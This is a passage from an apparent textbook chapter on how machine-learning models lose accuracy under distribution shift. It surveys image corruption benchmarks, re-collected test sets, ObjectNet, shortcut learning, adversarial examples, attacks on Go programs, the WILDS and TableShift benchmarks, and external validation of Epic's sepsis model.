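But ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on clean images, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. A second score therefore counts only the errors that corruption adds to a model's clean error rate. ResNet-50 scored 105 on this measure, meaning that corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better networks had brought almost no gain in robustness. Some larger designs did better, including ResNeXt-101, which scored 80.1.

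They also made short sequences in which an image changes very slightly from frame to frame. When the image grew or shrank a little, a smaller network, ResNet-18, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

Earlier experiments had found that training on images with one kind of blur did not help models handle other kinds. A broader change to the training images helped more. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs redrawn in the styles of paintings, as well as on the originals, improved its first score from 76.7 to 69.3.

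By 2025 ImageNet-C had become a poor test of unfamiliar conditions, because the largest image models train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, many blurred or badly compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found close matches for the ImageNet-C corruptions in one such collection. A high score may therefore mean only that a model was trained on similarly damaged images.

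Researchers designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models and 19 students on the same 16 categories, giving the students 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The best model matched or beat the best student in most conditions, though the students did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had done far better than models on tests of this kind.

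The comparison slightly favors the machines because it picks the best of the 58 models separately for each condition, whereas a team that deploys one model has to choose it before knowing what conditions it will meet. One large network scored 99.8% on the clean images, 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% on the stickers. After training on the same distortions, it scored 80.6% on the mosaics and 67.4% on the stickers, so the altered images still contained much of the information it needed.

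### Collecting the test set again

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of unaltered photographs by repeating the steps that had produced the original. They searched the same photo site, Flickr, for pictures from a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that matched each category, using nearly the same instructions. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs.

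Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test images than older models did. Recht and colleagues had first suspected that researchers had tuned their models to the old images over almost ten years of competition, but then the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. Across the models, the new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model at 70% on the old images scored about 57.5% on the new ones and a model at 80% scored about 68.6%. The ranking barely changed, and Hardt's 2025 textbook reports the same pattern for image benchmarks in general.

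The choice of photographs was the more likely cause. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of workers had accepted each picture as an example of its category, and built three test sets by applying different selection rules to the same pool.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average share of workers who accepted them | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Match the acceptance rates of the original test set | 73% | −11.8 |
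| Accept only pictures with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 |
| Take the pictures with the highest rates | 93% | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled pictures from Flickr, yet accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. That is about the gap between the weakest and strongest modern networks in the study.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the first rule. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so every acceptance rate was a rough estimate. They illustrate the problem with coins. Suppose someone has a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins, and flips each coin ten times to find fair coins that match the trick ones. A few fair coins will land heads all ten times and seem to match, but on the next ten flips they will land heads about half the time. In the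 same way, some of the new photographs had high acceptance rates by luck.

When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers, an average of 85.2% accepted the original images and 80.7% accepted the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. Most of the drop therefore came from the re-collected test set having harder pictures.

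But the lesson for a buyer of such a system hardly changes. The makers of the second test did not intend to make it harder, and they followed the published procedure as closely as they could. If a careful replication can differ this much in difficulty from the original, the buyer's own photographs will probably differ too.

### Familiar objects in odd poses

People usually photograph objects in familiar positions and places, so web photographs show chairs upright and teapots on tables. To build *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had nearly 6,000 online workers photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly chose the room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, so a worker might have to photograph a chair upside down in a bathroom. The researchers kept 50,000 of about 96,000 pictures and forbade anyone to train on them.

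Six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, across the 113 categories the two datasets share.

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that clutter, rather than poses, caused part of this loss. The networks had learned from pictures that usually show one large object, while many ObjectNet pictures show a cluttered room. He drew a box around the right object in each of 18,574 pictures and ran six networks on the contents of the box alone. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole pictures. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. He also found wrong labels and some objects that people could hardly recognise.

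Even so, Borji calculated that a gap of at least 15 points would remain after the most generous allowance for clutter, and he agreed that the networks did badly. His boxes also gave the networks help they would not get in practice, because someone who already knew the answer had drawn them.

A later experiment, reported in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), removed the clutter entirely by showing computer models of 51 objects, upright and rotated, on an empty background. People and machines chose between two names for each object. All five specialised vision networks were nearly perfect on upright objects. On rotated ones, the best network scored 70.1% and people scored 98.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

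The researchers chose about half of the rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong, which biases the test against machines. On the other half, which EfficientNet got right, the best of the five networks still scored only 82%, while people scored close to 100%.

Ollikka and colleagues also tested general-purpose models that handle both text and images. GPT-4 and Claude lost accuracy on rotated objects much as the specialised networks did, but Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, scored 97.7%. By 2024, therefore, unusual poses were no longer a problem for every system, but the weakness remained in the widely used image models on which developers build other systems. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) tested nine of these models and found that their internal descriptions of an object were not always stable as the viewpoint changed. CLIP, one of them, gave a stable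 description of a wooden side table from every angle, but not of a painting, which had two viewpoints that hid what it was.

### Shortcuts, and how to prove that a model uses one

The ObjectNet networks may have used rooms and poses as shortcuts, much as a readmission model might use a ward code. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) made the idea of shortcuts widely known. A model that recognises cows partly by the grass they stand on will do well on any test set with similar pictures, but badly on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

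A drop in accuracy on new images does not prove that the model relied on a shortcut, because the new images may just be harder. To test whether a model relies on a particular feature, researchers have to change that feature and see whether the predictions change.

Researchers can remove the feature, for example by replacing the grass behind a cow with a plain background, or keep only the feature, by erasing the cow. If the model still answers "cow" when only the grass is left, it has been using the grass. Researchers can also make two clues conflict. In an earlier experiment, Geirhos and colleagues gave pictures of one object the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly classified these pictures by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. Radiology researchers have used similar methods to find shortcuts in chest X-ray models.

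These edits can mislead because they make the picture unfamiliar. A model may fail on a cow with no background because its training images had no empty backgrounds, even if it makes little use of grass. The clearest evidence comes from planting the shortcut in the training data, so that the researcher knows exactly what it is.

Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit was between 0 and 4 or between 5 and 9. A single coloured pixel in the corner of each training image revealed the answer. Without the pixel, the same network could learn the task to 95% accuracy. When training with the pixel, Monin stopped a run early if accuracy stayed above 99% on images that had the pixel and was more than 45 points lower on images that did not. Such a network was getting fewer than 55% of ordinary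 digits right, which is close to guessing, and the problem did not show in its training accuracy.

Monin then tried to predict the failure from training records alone, such as how confident the network was at each step. The predictions were right 74% of the time on a test where guessing would give 50%, but only 58% when Monin applied the same predictor to a different type of network. This is a toy problem, so there is no reason to expect those figures to hold for a medical model.

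### Models that differ only in their random seed

In 100 of Monin's runs, the network never developed a lasting gap between its accuracy with and without the pixel. These runs used the same data and settings as the runs that failed. Only the random seed differed, which is the number that sets a network's starting values and usually the order in which it sees the training cases.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training method is underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. The team then can't use the test score to choose between them, and which one it gets depends on chance.

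"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes an experiment in which 50 copies of ResNet-50 were trained on ImageNet with only the random seed changed. The copies had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied far more on some of the ImageNet-C corruptions. The paper reports similar differences in other fields, including medical imaging and language processing. It uses the term "stress test" for a check that probes a specific property the ordinary score does not measure.

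Suppose the imaginary hospital trains its readmission model twice, and both versions reach an AUROC of 0.78. One depends mostly on blood tests and the other mostly on the ward code. When the ward changes its discharge policy, only the second version gets worse. If the hospital stress-tests the first version and then retrains every month with a new random seed, it may end up running a model like the second without having stress-tested it.

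However, some stress tests reveal few new differences between models. Across dozens of networks, accuracy on the original ImageNet test closely predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2. A team therefore has to guess which changes matter for its own system and test each version it intends to use against them.

### Small changes chosen to cause errors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. An altered picture often looks the same as the original to a person. None of the earlier changes were tailored to the model under test, except for the poses that EfficientNet helped to select.

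Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as a model's average chance of answering correctly over the kinds of damage it is likely to meet. They define adversarial robustness as its chance of answering correctly after the worst change within a small limit, where the attacker picks a separate change for each image.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, explained why the worst change can do so much damage. A simple model might multiply each of the 150,000 numbers in a small colour photograph by a weight and add up the results, with a positive total meaning "dog" and a negative one meaning "cat". Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and an attacker may change each number by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too little for most people to notice.

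If the attacker raises every number that has a positive weight and lowers every number that has a negative one, all the small effects add up:

150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.5

The changes raise a photograph's total from −0.7, a fairly clear cat, to 0.8, so the model labels it a dog. If the changes are the same size but their directions are random, most of them cancel out, and the total typically shifts by only √150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.004, which is nearly 400 times less. Random noise can therefore barely affect a model that still fails when changes of the same size are chosen to mislead it.

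Over small distances, real networks behave enough like simple sums for the method to work. Training calculates how the error changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, uses the same calculation to find how the error changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to increase it.

Experiments on real networks agree with the arithmetic. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that networks can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. Defences against attack also give only patchy protection against other changes. Recht and colleagues found that a network with a standard defence lost as much accuracy on re-collected images as its accuracy on the original images would predict. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that another defence, which attackers had already broken, still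 cut by 41% the rate at which a network changed its answer under ordinary small changes to the input.

Attacks also work on physical objects. Researchers printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern that made a Google image classifier label it a rifle. The security company McAfee put a strip of black tape on a speed limit sign and made a Tesla's driver-assistance camera misread it. But outside the laboratory, a slight rotation or a change of light can undo many attacks. Nick Frosst, then a researcher at Google Brain, pointed out that anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can take the sign down instead.

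Most AI systems have no attacker trying to fool them, so it is fair to object that adversarial images don't predict everyday failures well. But when people gain from a wrong answer, as with spam, fraud or malicious software, attackers are a normal part of use.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to odd positions

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory and can capture each other's groups by enclosing them. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human professional.

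In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Amateurs could beat this program, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the group.

The method also worked against other strong Go programs, and people could learn to use it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games with it in early 2023 without computer help during the games. A human opponent of moderate strength would have seen the threat.

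The kind of position changed, while the rules and goal of Go stayed the same. Two copies of KataGo rarely build rings like these against each other, so millions of training games had given the program little practice with them, and its average strength did not protect it in these positions.

KataGo's developers then added positions of this type to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this repair, as well as training the program against a series of new attackers and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of the repairs stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. The programs had learned to recognise particular examples of the trap without learning the general idea.

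KataGo's weakness is sobering because Go should be an easy case for AI. The rules are fixed, a computer can generate unlimited practice games, and the outcome of a finished game is always clear. A hospital has none of these advantages. But the attackers found the weakness by playing a great many games against a fixed copy of KataGo, whereas patients do not search for flaws in a hospital's risk score. The result is good evidence that excellent average performance can hide rare failures, but it gives little indication of how often a system will meet them by accident.

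### How well laboratory changes stand in for real ones

Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, weights all 15 corruptions equally because those frequencies are generally unknown, so a score on it does not estimate the error rate in any real setting.

A team that knows how often each condition occurs in its own setting can better estimate its overall error rate. Suppose a road camera errs on 5% of clear images, 20% of blurred ones and 40% of foggy ones. If 10% of its images are blurred and 2% are foggy, its overall error rate is 0.88 × 5% + 0.10 × 20% + 0.02 × 40%, or 7.2%. The plain average of the blurred and foggy error rates is 30%, which would badly mislead the team. The team can measure the error rate for each condition in the laboratory, but it can learn how often each condition occurs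 only by observing the road.

The calculation also leaves out any change that nobody thought to simulate. ImageNet-C does not simulate objects being rotated or partly hidden behind others, though both are common in real photographs. Li and colleagues instead deliberately chose distortions that hardly ever occur, as a stand-in for surprises in general. Good results on these distortions are encouraging, but a model that copes with mosaics of tiny pictures may still fail when the lens is dirty.

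Some researchers think it unfair to call the models fragile, because people also make mistakes on altered images. The strongest support for this view comes from Ollikka and colleagues, who showed people the rotated objects with and without a time limit. With no limit, people took two seconds on average and were nearly always right. When they saw the objects for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell towards that of the networks. Part of the human advantage therefore seems to come from extra thinking time, which the specialised networks in that study did not have.

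However, people and networks got different images wrong, even when the people had only a glimpse. Li and colleagues made the same comparison using a measure that is 1 when two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Their values ranged from 0 to about 0.4, including for models as accurate as people. A user who judges by eye which pictures are difficult will therefore often mispredict which ones the model will get wrong.

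## Benchmarks built from real differences between places and years

Researchers with labelled data from several places or years can train a model on data from some of them and test it on the rest. For example, they can directly measure how much accuracy a tumour detector loses when it moves to another hospital. Laboratory distortions show which changes can hurt a model, but not how large that loss is. A benchmark fixes the data and the division into training and test cases so that different teams can compare results.

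### New hospitals, cameras and countries

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled the ten datasets in *WILDS* with help from specialists in each field. In nine of them, the test cases come from hospitals, cameras, years or other sources that were not in the training data. In the tenth, a collection of online comments, the training data include every demographic group, and the model is scored on the group where it does worst.

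| Task | What is new in the test | Comparison score | Score in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap photos | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Genetic treatment of cells, from images | Laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Biochemical properties of molecules | Molecular structures | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Wheat heads in field photos | Countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
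| Toxic online comments | Nothing (worst group against average) | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Wealth from satellite images | Countries | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Star ratings from product reviews | Reviewers (10th percentile against average) | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Code completion | Software projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The measures differ between rows, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

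A model may score low in a new country because it wasn't trained on wheat from there, or because the wheat grows more densely and is harder for any model to count. To separate these causes, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a set of the same size that included some images from the test countries, and scored both models on the same kind of images. The second model scored 63.3 and the first 49.6, so the lack of training images from those countries accounts for the difference. They used the same comparison for cell images, land use and wealth.

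The tumour figures are harder to interpret. The comparison score comes from slides at the training hospitals, so some of the 23-point loss may arise because the new hospital's slides are more difficult to read. Scores at the new hospital also varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

Two changes in conditions can reduce accuracy more together than separately. In the land-use data, accuracy differed between world regions only when the researchers also tested on data from later years. Testing each change alone would not have revealed this.

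### Later years

*Wild-Time* (2022) tests models on changes over time, using six tasks from five datasets in areas including facial recognition, news and healthcare. Models did much worse on all six when the time period changed. Koh and colleagues also tested changes over time in Amazon and Yelp reviews, as well as changes of user and product category, but many of those shifts caused only modest losses, so the passage of time alone is a poor guide to how much a model's performance will drop.

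### Tables of records

Hospitals, banks and welfare offices mostly use tables, with one row per person and one column per fact. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, built 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from such data. Each task tests a model on a kind of person or institution left out of its training data. Accuracy fell most, by 34.5 percentage points, when models predicted whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly. It fell 22.6 points when models predicted repayment of home-equity loans for applicants with a different estimated risk level. Four tasks, including these two, lost more than 10 points. The other eleven lost between 1.25 and 6.3 points, among them sepsis (6.1, for a different length of stay), 30-day readmission of diabetic patients (5.9, for a different source of admission) and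 income (1.25, for a different region).

Gardner and colleagues found that losses were larger where the outcome became much more or less common, with a correlation of about 0.7, but found no clear relation between the losses and concept shift. A change in how common the outcome is can lower accuracy even if the model recognises each outcome as well as before. Suppose a model is right about 95% of people who repay and 50% of people who default. If defaults rise from 10% to 40% of applicants, its accuracy falls from 90.5% to 77%.

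Liu, Wang and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five datasets from the US census and traffic records, mostly to compare one state or city with another. They divided each drop in performance into a part due to a different mix of cases and a part due to different outcomes for similar cases.

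The method builds a shared population that gives most weight to the kinds of case common in both places. In an invented example, graduates are 30% of workers in the old place and 10% in the new one. Each group's weight is the product of its two shares divided by their sum, which gives 0.075 for graduates and 0.394 for everyone else, so graduates are 16% of the shared population. Suppose the model errs on 10% of graduates and 20% of others in the old place, and on 40% of graduates and 25% of others in the new one.

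| Population | Error with old outcomes | Error with new outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Old place | 17.0% | |
| Shared population | 18.4% | 27.4% |
| New place | | 26.5% |

The error rises by 9.5 points. Nine of those points come from the shared population, where the mix of people is constant and only the outcomes differ, so changed outcomes account for about 95% of the increase.

Liu and colleagues applied this to 169 pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than eight points. Changed outcomes for similar cases were the main cause in 80% of the pairs according to the paper's introduction, but 87% according to its results section. They chose the examples below to cover a wide range. The last column shows how much of the variation in models' accuracy on new data is explained by a straight-line fit to their accuracy on old data.

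| Task and change | Loss, in points | Share due to changed outcomes | Explained by old accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
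| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income, younger to older Californians (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

They attribute this to information missing from the tables. A photograph of a cat contains nearly everything a person needs to label it, but a census record doesn't describe the local economy. Two managers with identical records can earn very different amounts in California and Puerto Rico, so no single model can be right about both, and a model that improves in Puerto Rico may have to get worse in California.

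The two papers disagree less than they seem to, partly because they count label shift differently. Label shift also changes how likely an outcome is for a given record. Liu and colleagues' method counts that under changed outcomes, whereas Gardner and colleagues measure it as a change in the frequency of the outcome. The results also depend on what is held out. Gardner and colleagues split loan applicants by estimated risk, which almost guarantees a change in the repayment rate. For a team working with tabular data, outcomes will probably differ in the new place, and checking the inputs for change will not be enough. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* proposes a method for searching for a small set of columns that could explain why a model does worse after such a change.

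### Accuracy on the line

If the best model on old data were also the best on new data, a team could choose a model without any new labels. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that this often holds. They plotted many models by their accuracy on old and new data, and the points fell close to a straight line. The pattern held for variants of two standard image collections, the re-collected ImageNet test, satellite images and camera-trap photographs. It also held across network designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training.

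The line appears when the accuracies are plotted on a scale stretched at both ends. A rise from 98% to 99% then counts as much as a rise from 50% to about 61%, which is reasonable because both are hard to achieve. The line describes only how models rank, so a model on it can still lose 20 percentage points of accuracy in a new place.

Miller and colleagues also reported weaker relations for some artificially damaged images and for the tumour slides in WILDS. Gardner and colleagues found a rising trend across their tables, with a correlation of 0.81. But this correlation pools 15 tasks, so part of the trend must come from some tasks being easier than others in both settings. Liu and colleagues looked at one change at a time and found that the line broke down where outcomes had changed. In the accident data, a model's accuracy in California gave almost no information about its accuracy in Oregon.

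### The best model on average and the patients it fails

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a group led by researchers at MIT, raise a stronger objection in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They argue that a straight line for all the new data can hide large groups of cases for which the line slopes the other way.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several benchmarks, varying the design, starting weights and training settings, and recorded which new cases each model got right. Their program, OODSelect, then searched for a set of new cases on which models with higher accuracy on old data did worse. It gives every new case a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to lower the correlation between the models' accuracy on old data and on the set, with a penalty that keeps the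 set near a chosen size. If each model is plotted as a point by these two accuracies, a correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising line, and −1 that they lie on a falling one. The researchers counted anything below −0.3 as a reversal. The table shows the largest set they found for each benchmark.

| Task | New data | Models | Share of new data with a reversed trend |
|---|---|---|---|
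| Chest X-rays, normal or not | Another hospital system | 1,800 | 75% |
| Toxic comments | Other demographic groups | 710 | 50% |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital 5 | 944 | 40% |
| Five kinds of object | Another photo collection | 4,200 | 30% |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital 4 | 944 | 25% |
| Animal species | Another camera site | 2,980 | 25% |
| Seven kinds of object | Sketches | 2,804 | 6% |

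The X-ray models were trained on four collections of images and tested on a fifth, which had 71,433 images. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the original collections and their accuracy on the fifth was 0.86 when all 71,433 images were used, but −0.60 on a selected set of 55,000.

A model can have the better average accuracy and still be worse for three-quarters of patients if it does much better on the remaining quarter. In an invented example with 1,000 patients and one X-ray each, model A reads 600 of the first 750 X-rays correctly and 230 of the other 250, while model B reads 615 and 190 correctly. Model A is more accurate overall, by 83% to 80.5%, but model B is more accurate for the first 750 patients, by two percentage points. The share of patients for whom a model is worse does not show how much worse it is for them.

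Because a program searching through 70,000 images might find almost any pattern, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the cases with one group of models and measured the correlation on other models. The reversal weakened but remained when the two groups used different kinds of network. Random sets of the same size kept the rising trend, and sets of the most often misclassified cases had a correlation near zero, so hard or mislabelled images do not explain the result. The search found only a small set among the sketches, which also suggests that it cannot find just any pattern.

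The sets also reflected some medical features of the patients. X-ray models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) and on patients whose X-rays showed a widened centre of the chest. But the search doesn't identify the shortcut responsible, if there is one. Asking language and image models to describe the selected photographs gave inconsistent results.

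The university's account goes further than the paper. In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, describes the best average model as possibly "the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data." The experiments show that, across hundreds or thousands of models, accuracy on the selected cases tends to fall as accuracy on the old data rises. At the −0.3 cut-off this trend is weak, with old accuracy accounting for about 9% of the variation in accuracy on the selected cases, so the top model could easily rank in the middle on those cases. The trend also covers models from poor to excellent, while a hospital usually chooses among a few good ones. Still, the result shows that a hospital cannot use a high average at another site as evidence that a model is the best choice for each large group of its patients.

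### Special training methods against plain training

Plain training reduces the average error over the training cases. Many researchers have designed methods that also use labels for the source of each case, such as the hospital it came from, hoping the model will learn what the sources have in common. Koh and colleagues tested three of these methods. CORAL penalises a network if its internal features have different averages and spreads at different hospitals. IRM penalises features that need a different final step at each hospital. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever hospital currently has the highest error.

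On the tumour slides, plain training scored 70.3 at the new hospital, Group DRO 68.4, IRM 64.2 and CORAL 59.5. On animal species, CORAL scored 32.8, slightly above plain training's 31.0, and IRM scored only 15.1. Among the remaining tasks, only the comments task showed a gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed (2020), an earlier suite of image datasets, had led to a similar conclusion, and *Wild-Time* found that none of 13 approaches was consistently better than plain training over time.

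On the toxic comments, where the problem was a neglected group rather than a new place, Group DRO raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 56% to 70%. CORAL and IRM reached about 66%, but Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to the extra copies of minority-group comments that their versions of both methods used. Giving rare cases more weight can help when the training data contain them. It doesn't help much with tabular data, where Liu and colleagues found that rebalancing methods performed about the same as XGBoost, a standard program that combines many decision trees.

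Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, and none consistently beat XGBoost and similar tree-based methods. Several specialized methods narrowed the gap between accuracy on old and new data, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the old data. Methods designed to handle a change in the outcome's frequency often lowered accuracy on both. A model advertised as having a small gap may therefore be equally mediocre on old and new data, so a buyer should also ask for its accuracy on new data.

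Results also depend on how a team chooses among candidate models, but the evidence on which method works better conflicts. On DomainBed, choosing by accuracy on data from the training sources gave better results on new sources. On WILDS, choosing by accuracy on an additional source not used in training was as good or better. Koh and colleagues suggest the findings differ because WILDS has many more sources, while DomainBed has a few very different ones, such as cartoons and photographs.

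Retraining only the last layer of a network takes less computation than any of these. The early layers extract features, and the last layer combines them into a prediction. If a network relies on grass to recognise cows, a team can keep the early layers and refit the last one on pictures in which grass is no guide. This can work only if the early layers also extract features of the cow itself, and the team has to find suitable pictures. Neither Koh and colleagues nor Gardner and colleagues included this method in their comparisons.

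### A little local data

The WILDS comparison of mixed and unmixed training also shows how much local data helps. Replacing some training images with images from the test countries raised the wheat score by 13.7 points and the land-use score by 16.3. No special method came close to either gain. Many teams couldn't do the same, because the mixed models learned from a substantial number of labelled local cases.

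Liu and colleagues conclude that even a small labelled sample from the new place "goes a long way" if a team uses it to choose between models. They also looked for a good way to use a small labelling budget. They trained one income model on California and another on Puerto Rico, using the population the two places share, and fitted a simple decision tree to find where the models disagreed most. The tree picked out people with degrees who worked in management, business and education jobs. They then compared adding 250 random Puerto Rican records with adding 250 from that group, and report that targeting the collection can be useful. They describe this as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis, and finding the group requires some labelled records from the new place.

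### Broad pretraining

Since about 2021, developers have often started from a model already trained on a very large, general dataset. CLIP, for instance, was trained to match images with captions from the web, and can sort images into categories that a user types in. Fewer conditions may be new to a model whose training data included sketches, night photographs and pictures from every continent.

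In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues tested models of this type without training them further. On the selected sets, ordinary models had shown a falling trend, but these models showed a rising one, with correlations from 0.62 on the five kinds of object to 1.00 on the tumour slides. They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. The models had not trained on the hospitals or cameras that count as "old" in the experiment, so both sets of data may have been equally unfamiliar. Alternatively, the models may already have seen all of the data, because many of the datasets are public. Correlation also doesn't measure how accurate the models were.

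The best sign of what happens to the losses comes from the distorted photographs in the last chapter. Web collections already held the common kinds of damage, but a large network still failed on some kinds chosen to be rare. The losses seem to have moved to rarer conditions, at least for photographs. The result is much weaker evidence about tissue slides, which have few counterparts on the web.

Training on larger collections of data may help least with tables. Many tables contain personal data, and Gardner and colleagues point out that researchers cannot gather them from the internet as they do images and text. Missing columns are a bigger problem. A model trained on every other table in the world still could not tell from a Puerto Rican manager's record what local employers pay, unless the record or another source contained that information.

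### What a benchmark score leaves out

Koh and colleagues and Gardner and colleagues both admitted only datasets in which a standard model lost accuracy. That is sensible for comparing remedies, but researchers cannot use these benchmarks to estimate how often a move to a new place causes a loss. Koh and colleagues rejected several real shifts. In one, a model predicted whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police would be carrying a weapon. It did much worse for some races and areas, but training a model specifically on those groups did not help, so the shift was not the cause. Koh and colleagues suspect biased policing had made the records noisier for those groups.

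Those records also show why a benchmark can't test whether its target is the right one. They cover only people whom officers decided to stop, and scoring a model on them means accepting that selection. The diabetes task in TableShift has a similar weakness. Its target is a diagnosis and its test group differs from its training group by race, yet the health survey with blood tests suggested that some racial groups are more likely to have undiagnosed diabetes. A model that predicts "no diagnosis" for someone with undiagnosed diabetes is marked correct. Koh and colleagues themselves list a biased choice of outcome among the causes of unequal healthcare that are unrelated to distribution shift.

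Nobody acts on a benchmark prediction, so the patients in the dataset have the same outcomes whatever the model predicts. Accuracy also counts a missed case of sepsis and a false alarm as one error each. In a working hospital, a false alarm takes a nurse away from another patient, and a correct alarm may prevent the outcome that the model predicted.

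## Medical models tested outside the hospitals that built them

Benchmarks score models that researchers trained for an experiment. External validation can also cover products that hospitals have already bought, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, which researchers have tested repeatedly.

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and patients treated early are more likely to survive. Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

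### Epic's first sepsis model

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 admissions, 6.6% of which involved sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's sensitivity in that test as 33% and its specificity as 83% at an alert threshold of 6. For every 1,000 admissions, the model therefore flagged 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis, missed the other 44, and flagged about 159 of the 934 patients without sepsis. Staff got alerts on about 18% of admissions, a figure also given in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, and only 12% of those alerts were correct.

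The AUROC in Michigan was 0.63. Epic had stated a confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites.

Patel and colleagues pooled the Michigan result with two later studies, covering 922,754 admissions at 11 sites. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, and even the best site's 0.72 was below the lower end of Epic's interval. The sites also differed far more than chance would explain. Nine of them belonged to one hospital network, where the same product scored from 0.54 to 0.72, so the pooled average is a poor forecast for any single hospital. The two hospitals with the lowest scores had the highest sepsis rates, about 12% of admissions.

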